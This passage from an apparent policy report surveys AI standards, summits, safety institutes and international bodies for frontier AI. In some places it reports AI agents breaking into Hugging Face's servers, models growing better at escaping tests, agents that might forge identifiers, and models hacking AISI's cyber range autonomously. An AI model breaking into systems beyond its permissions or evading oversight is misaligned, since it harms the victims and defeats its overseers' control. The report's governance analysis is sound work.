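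ISO/IEC 42001 didn't qualify for this treatment. Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to have a quality management system. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, partly because it defines risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, while the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women may pose little risk to its maker's goals but a large risk to the women. The Commission's conclusion didn't surprise the drafters because, as Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office had already pointed to a mismatch in May 2024.

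### Trade rules, customers and courts

World trade rules favour international standards over regional ones. WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru won a case against the EU under this rule in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, but an international food standard let sellers of other species use it with a qualifier. If another country challenged Europe's AI standards, the EU would probably answer that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 can't protect people's rights as the AI Act requires.

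The threat of a challenge is weaker than it was in 2002. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. The rule covers goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI supplied as an online service. Trade rules can influence how a government regulates AI, but they don't oblige it to regulate.

Customers can bind companies to a standard quickly by making it a condition of a contract. Microsoft, for example, has required some suppliers of sensitive AI systems to meet ISO/IEC 42001. This works best on companies that need the contract. A frontier developer that has more demand than its computing power can serve may turn away a customer that insists on a standard. Customers also have no such leverage over the unreleased models that developers test internally, because they don't buy them.

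Standards can also affect who pays after an accident. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it found its own violation through an internal review while following a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Elsewhere, a court may treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but doesn't have to. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners fitted radios at the time, but the judges still held the company liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment. An AI developer that met every published standard could lose for the same reason if the standards didn't cover an obvious danger.

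### Europe's late standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. The European Files lists ten subjects in the request, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity. The first deadline was April 2025. The standards bodies missed it and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

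ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the European committee, JTC 21, declined to develop two of the most important standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Joint standards might have saved work and made compliance easier for companies that sell worldwide, but they might also have failed the Commission's test, as ISO/IEC 42001 did. When about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the European drafts in February 2025, they still found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

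In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their delayed AI standards. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a positive enquiry would be enough for these standards, and experts would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. It meant that a company could gain legal protection by following a standard with known faults.

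The first resulting standard was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was three years and five months after the request, longer than the Montreal Protocol took to go from first talks to legal force. EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects, and the other standards for the Act were still in development by late October.

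The EU responded to the delay by postponing part of the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to missing standards and late preparations by national authorities. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A company that follows EN 18286 today is therefore preparing for duties that don't yet apply. The regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must obey both the AI Act and product-safety laws, which will give the same experts more work.

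Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU only gave itself more time. But companies needed the time, because without standards each would have had to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" required, and national regulators might have disagreed with the answer. The delay hurts people whom a hiring or policing system treats unfairly before the rules apply.

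The delay also shows how dependence on standards can weaken a law, since anyone who slows the standards committee may slow the law as well. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies less to gain from stalling, although lawmakers have now postponed them once.

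The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the experts fail. These too give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, though it might reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate.

### Who writes Europe's standards

These texts can have legal effects, so it matters who drafts them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that the group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025.

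The Commission replied that in a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two figures may count different people, and they certainly use different categories, so an "independent" in the survey could be a consultant in the campaigners' count. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

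The Commission also defended the role of industry, because turning a law into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and companies are the main users of the result. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who employs the drafters. The Commission argued that the public has no overriding interest in the minutes because a draft is not part of EU law until its reference appears in the Official Journal. By then, however, the drafters have made their choices. The Commission also said that releasing the minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

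In a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the European Commission for clarifying its own role but found that important questions about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure more openness in the bodies that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

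Groups outside industry have some influence. EU law gives a formal role to organisations for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and all four follow JTC 21's work. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation, ANEC, says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

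A group can have a seat in the standards process but lack the staff to use it. In slides for a standards meeting in January 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and ETUC doesn't have an expert in each of the 34 countries. It may issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right has "limited teeth".

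The membership figures are weak evidence that companies have diluted the standards. The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 suggests it is willing to reject a text that companies would have found convenient. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but they can't vote or write the technical content. Their main power is therefore to reject a text, and each rejection causes more delay.

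### American and Chinese influence

Americans and Chinese have worked together in SC 42 despite their governments' rivalry. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. American companies largely decide for themselves what to propose, with some coordination from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Chinese government, by contrast, sets national priorities for standards and encourages companies to pursue them abroad.

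China can also make a standard compulsory at home, rather than relying, as the EU does, on a presumption that companies following a standard comply with the law. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video according to a mandatory national standard. Chinese developers must follow it whether or not a customer asks them to.

American worries about Chinese influence focus on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Its standards, called recommendations, are voluntary, but poorer countries often adopt them because they lack the staff to write their own. By 2019 ZTE, Dahua and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies were shaping such standards and that international bodies were promoting burdensome rules.

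Every country influences standards by submitting proposals, which other members can reject. Huawei took its plan for a new internet protocol to the ITU in 2019, but the plan stalled after Western governments and internet engineers objected. They could stop it because they took part in the discussions. If the United States withdrew from these standards bodies, Chinese proposals would be easier to pass.

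The ITU has worked on AI subjects such as health care and ways to show whether an image is genuine. It also runs a database of AI standards with ISO and IEC. These can be useful to a country with few specialists, but no one is writing limits for frontier models at the ITU.

### Do any standards cover frontier risk?

The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested standards on general-purpose models by October 2026. JTC 21's current work supports the rules for high-risk systems, and some titles sound more relevant to frontier AI than they are. One example is prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity listed by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. It supports the part of the AI Act about protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas in July OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

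NIST's voluntary 2023 framework describes a general process for managing AI risk, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and with hacking. In January 2025, NIST released a second draft of separate guidance, which advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it, protect the model from theft, and delay release until they can manage the risk of misuse. The draft focuses on people who misuse a model and provides little guidance on models that escape their developers' control.

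In February 2026 NIST's testing centre, CAISI, also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify them. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had carried a standard identifier, the company might have learned much sooner whose they were. Identifiers would help most with agents that stay within their permissions, since an agent that breaks into servers might also discard or forge its identifier.

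The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers frontier risk more fully than any other document, though it isn't a standard. Independent experts drafted it in a little over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms.

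| Document | Status | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | Not named | Not named | A plan for telling users |
| EN 18286 | Legal effect since October 2026 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Procedures for high-risk systems |
| NIST's generative AI supplement | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | Names weapons and hacking | No separate category | Suggested practices |
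| NIST's misuse guidance | Second draft, January 2025 | Main subject | Not covered | Advice on responding to misuse |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code from 2025 | Covered | Covered | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The European Union's July regulation confirms that following the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity. Signatories can rely on the code to show how they comply, but the Commission is freer to disagree than it would be if they had followed a standard.

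The lack of standards has not delayed the rules for frontier models. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. The high-risk rules, which waited for standards, are still on hold. This is a good reason to use a code while methods for testing models are changing quickly. A standard would probably last longer and could spread to other countries more easily. California requires large frontier developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their safety plans, but nobody has written a standard on loss of control for them to use.

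If the Commission requested such standards in January 2027 and the first took as long as EN 18286, that standard would have legal effect in June 2030. Until then, the Commission can still fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, whether or not it signed the code, but not one that keeps its models out of Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

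## What summits and safety institutes have changed

The AI summits and most safety institutes have no power to fine developers, so what they achieve depends on governments and companies choosing to cooperate. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Governments behind the main text | Who stayed out | What exists because of it |
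|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended | A regular scientific report on AI safety |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety frameworks from several large developers |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States and Britain | Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI |
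| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries at first, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Company promises on usage data and language testing |

The Bletchley summit focused on catastrophic risk, and its signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Eight companies also agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Governments backed a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team had an interim version ready by May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and two full editions have followed. Britain's testing institute also dates from the summit, but Britain would probably have created it anyway,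 because the taskforce it grew out of had started work months earlier.

At Seoul, ministers hoped to propose shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* lists 27 countries and the EU among those that reached agreement at Seoul. China took part but didn't sign the ministers' statement. The Paris text contained no thresholds, so the more important result of Seoul was a set of promises by companies.

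France invited governments to a summit in Paris to discuss jobs, energy use and public access to AI, as well as safety. The British government refused to sign the summit's statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the summit.

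The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that about 118 countries took part in New Delhi. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration without any concrete commitments. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government magazine New India Samachar, later put the total at 91. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) noted that all the G7 countries signed, which includes both governments that had refused to sign in Paris.

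The American signature is weak evidence that Washington wants rules. According to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight at the same summit and urged other countries to build on American technology. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) interpreted the signature as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures.

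India did better on investment, and a minister expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years. Companies promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them.

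The agenda could change so quickly because the summits have no permanent secretariat and each host sets its own priorities. France and India both wanted investment and AI industries of their own, and from January 2025 the American government no longer pushed for safety. The wider agenda also attracted countries with little reason to attend a meeting about models they don't build. Switzerland, which plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could return the agenda to catastrophic risk, but it would probably lose some signatures if it asked countries to commit to more than India did.

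Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called such meetings "pageantry" and wanted them to lead to binding agreements. She also expected the Paris summit to play down safety in favour of growth, and it did. None of the four summits has led to a binding agreement on frontier AI. A summit could still be worth holding if the promises companies made there changed their behaviour, and the Seoul promises are the best place to look for such a change.

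### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. The law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

Each signatory promised to assess its models' risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what it would do if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies had until the Paris summit to publish all this in a safety framework.

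METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. So at most 12 companies met the deadline, and xAI did so only with a draft that it didn't finalise until August 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, so the mix of nationalities that impressed lawyers at the signing had less effect than they hoped.

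Most of the published frameworks commit companies to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored them against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found many promises too vague to show what a company would do or whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at the others would score 54%.

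These scores measure documents, and a developer could write an excellent framework and ignore it. Compliance is harder to judge. In March 2025 Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was keeping them, and no government imposed a penalty. The promises can also weaken under competition, as in the race game. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

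Lawmakers have since given some frameworks more force. Under a California law in effect since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Bengio had said at Seoul that formal regulation would have to back up the promises. But punishing companies for breaking promises, without specifying what they must promise, also gives them a reason to promise less. If the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues describe stay vague, prosecutors may find little to enforce.

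### What the pledge caused

The pledge could have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first eleven days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. This timing suggests that the pledge did prompt several of the nine, since six companies are unlikely to have published so close together without a common deadline.

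Some of these companies would soon have had to write a similar framework anyway. Later that year, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, which also requires a safety framework, so the pledge may have brought their publication forward by only about six months. Meta's case is better evidence that the pledge itself had an effect, because Meta published a framework but refused to sign the EU code.

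*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of pledges, made to the Biden administration from July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes technical guidance that may have helped its members comply. But all six were among the first seven companies to sign, and early signatories scored better. Companies that already took safety seriously may have both signed first and joined the Forum, so the difference doesn't show that either step changed their behaviour.

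The Seoul pledge probably had the most effect on companies that had the staff to write a framework but hadn't yet written one. It had little effect on companies that already had one, and apparently none on six others. There is no evidence that it made any company cancel a model.

### Who reports to the OECD

The G7's code of conduct of October 2023 lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Under the OECD's reporting scheme, organisations answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

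Twenty organisations filed the first reports in April 2025, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a South Korean private school. Meta, xAI and the big Chinese developers did not file. Reporting is open to any organisation, and frontier developers face no penalty for not taking part.

The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. Outsiders can compare them with a company's other statements, and a false answer might help someone who later sued the company. But a developer that says it tests for dangerous abilities doesn't have to share the tests, so readers can't tell a thorough programme from a superficial one. Only someone with access to the model could do that, and this is the job of the safety institutes.

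### The network of institutes

The institutes agreed at Seoul to work together and first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the summits had already done with their titles. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fairly describes what the members do.

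Their joint exercises have mostly been trials of testing methods. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to make things up about a text it had been given. For the next exercise, members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get a model to break its rules. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI model that graded the answers was more reliable in some cases than in others. The differences between languages make New Delhi's promise of more language testing relevant to safety. A third exercise, in 2025, tried out ways of testing agents for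 data leaks, fraud and hacking.

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission, but they need the developer's consent to test unreleased ones, and each country has usually negotiated that consent separately. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

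In July 2026, about twenty months after its first meeting, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model to perform at its best, and record the results. It is modest, but a treaty that relied on institutes to recognise one another's findings would need it. Members also have to decide how much to publish. Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, or that could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test.

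Membership gives an institute no legal powers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI is a research organisation within a British ministry. It can't order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception in the network. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

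### What an institute can measure

AISI showed how much it can learn with a developer's cooperation when it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into, and this one imitates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route for models to find.

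| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but this doesn't prove that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), though even 78% is a high rate for such a cheap attack.

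AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. They come closer to showing what someone could do with stolen weights, or what agents might do in a developer's own tests. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards in its tests before the July break-in.

The range was also easier than a real target in some respects. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no internet access, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that passes may be capable of more.

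A regulator that blocked a release on this evidence would have to defend the setup error in court. It would also need harder tests quickly, because a range that every new model solves can no longer be used to tell which model is more dangerous. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range and expected it to last, but the Astra models solved it on first use.

### What AISI could do with the finding

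Constantin reported that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, ending on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, and the public learned of the result two weeks later. AISI therefore had four days after testing to influence the release, and could do so only by persuasion.

OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access, Thesis9 reported. It is hard to know how much AISI influenced these measures, because OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical", the top level of its framework for cyber risk, in its own assessment. AISI's results supported that rating.

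This is close to the extreme case in the Seoul promises. OpenAI's model had reached a threshold the company had set, so the company had to decide whether its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. It decided that they did, and nothing in the pledge gives an outsider the final say. The decision may have been right, but the published result can't show whether it was, because AISI's range tested the model without those safeguards.

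AISI could also warn potential victims without anyone's consent. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their resilience. Such advice is useful even if no other government acts on it, provided that hospitals and companies follow it.

The finding might have more legal effect in the EU than in the UK. The EU's AI Office could use the published results to justify questioning OpenAI or running its own evaluation, and it has the power to act on what it finds. AISI has no comparable way to reach developers that neither cooperate with it nor sell in Europe. It plans to test other laboratories' models on the range. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can test the model without permission, but by then anyone else can download it too.

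## Whether rules need every country: the UN, China's new organisation and coalitions

A government usually needs other governments to join it if its rules are to bind developers abroad. Wide membership leaves fewer countries where a developer could do what its own country forbids. A country that helped to write a rule also has less reason to dismiss it as someone else's. But larger groups tend to agree on less. Suppose five governments discuss ten possible duties for developers, from reporting incidents to pausing training. One would accept all ten, and the others would stop at eight, six, three and one. If all five must agree, they can adopt only one duty. The three most willing governments could adopt six by themselves, but those duties would achieve little if most developers were in the other two countries.

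Frontier AI looks a lot like that last case. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, or about 75% of the world total. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. An agreement among the 191 UN members other than the United States and China would therefore have covered at most about 130,000, or 9% of the world's AI compute.

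How many countries a rule needs also depends on how much computing it allows for a training run. In 2025, few countries other than the United States and China could have supplied the 30,000 or so H100 chips needed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. Almost any country could find the 300 needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and so become a haven for developers avoiding the rule. The United States and China could start with a high limit and leave most other countries out for a while, but MIRI's much lower limit would need nearly every country to take part.

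### The universal option at the UN

The UN is the obvious forum for bringing together nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write a yearly report that should be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. For example, they could report that models are getting better at escaping from tests, but they could not tell governments to cap training. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the evidence and compare their policies. Neither body covers military AI, so the promise about military decisions that Bessent says Trump and Xi made is outside their mandate.

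The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in became public. The General Assembly had asked only for a summary by the meeting's two co-chairs, so the official output records the discussion without committing anyone to anything. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. The co-chairs are then supposed to look for common ground among governments to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024.

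Critics of universal forums argue that consensus produces the weakest text anyone will accept, as in the example of the five governments. The UN's record on autonomous weapons supports their argument. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under a convention that works by consensus, and more than a decade later they had not agreed on any new rules.

The General Assembly can act without consensus by voting. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But a vote can't make the losing side cooperate, and the panel most needs cooperation from American companies. Its experts can write their reports without governments agreeing on the contents, but they need information to work from. Most of what the public knows about the July break-in came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and evaluators to whom OpenAI gave access, and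 a UN panel with no right to demand records would have learned little more.

The panel is still useful to a country without a testing institute, because it gives the government an expert assessment that neither the US nor China wrote. The assessment can inform the government's decisions about AI, but it doesn't restrain developers.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has told reporters that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, but it has also founded its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more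 countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The WAICO agreement is a treaty, but the organisation isn't part of the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

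WAICO's planned work is mostly about spreading AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO is also meant to widen access and promote safe AI, but none of these accounts mentions inspections or limits on training. The Council of Europe's convention is therefore still the only treaty with rules for AI systems themselves.

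Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. Their study came out in June, a month before the signing. They scored each one's emphasis on seven groups of principles, from 0 to 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

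WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO was also open to any sovereign state and, unlike groups such as the G7, did not require members to share values. Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing organisation combined open membership with an agenda centred on development.

The scale exaggerates the contrast because it treats safety as the opposite of development. A body that gave full weight to all five principles in the formula would score +1, more than the UN, so a high score doesn't prove that WAICO will neglect safety. The Chinese plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The researchers admit that the comparison is also uneven, because they judged WAICO by a founding statement and several others by negotiated law. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they were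 frank about how unfinished the organisation was. They gave it 1 out of 5 for basics such as a budget and voting rules, and cited sceptics who asked who would pay and who would decide.

The main Western response has been to stay out, with neither the United States nor any EU country among the first 29 members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) called WAICO part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seemed less worried. He attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

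WAICO includes countries such as Russia and Iran that are unlikely to join a Western coalition, so it could one day help to close regulatory havens for frontier AI. But its support for open-source AI could conflict with any agreement to keep dangerous models from spreading. Members could also use WAICO to pursue standards that had stalled at ISO or the ITU. China might then argue that WAICO's standards count as international under trade rules because the organisation is open to all states.

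### The call from Norway and Finland

On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual meeting in New York, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the names. Norway and Finland led the initiative. The other European countries that signed were Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

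The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
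- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

The third demand combines the two routes that researchers usually present as rivals. The safety institutes' network and the UN panel could supply tests and evidence immediately, while governments negotiated a new institution. An institution with inspectors would probably need a treaty, as the IAEA did. The new institution would set standards and enable verification, but when a model crossed a threshold, it would only convene states, not halt a training run. Even that would go beyond current arrangements, since no rule required governments to meet about AISI's December results on OpenAI's hacking-capable models.

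The text is a political commitment that uses the cautious verb "explore" and leaves the thresholds undefined, so agreement on it doesn't show that Germany and Kazakhstan would accept the same limit.

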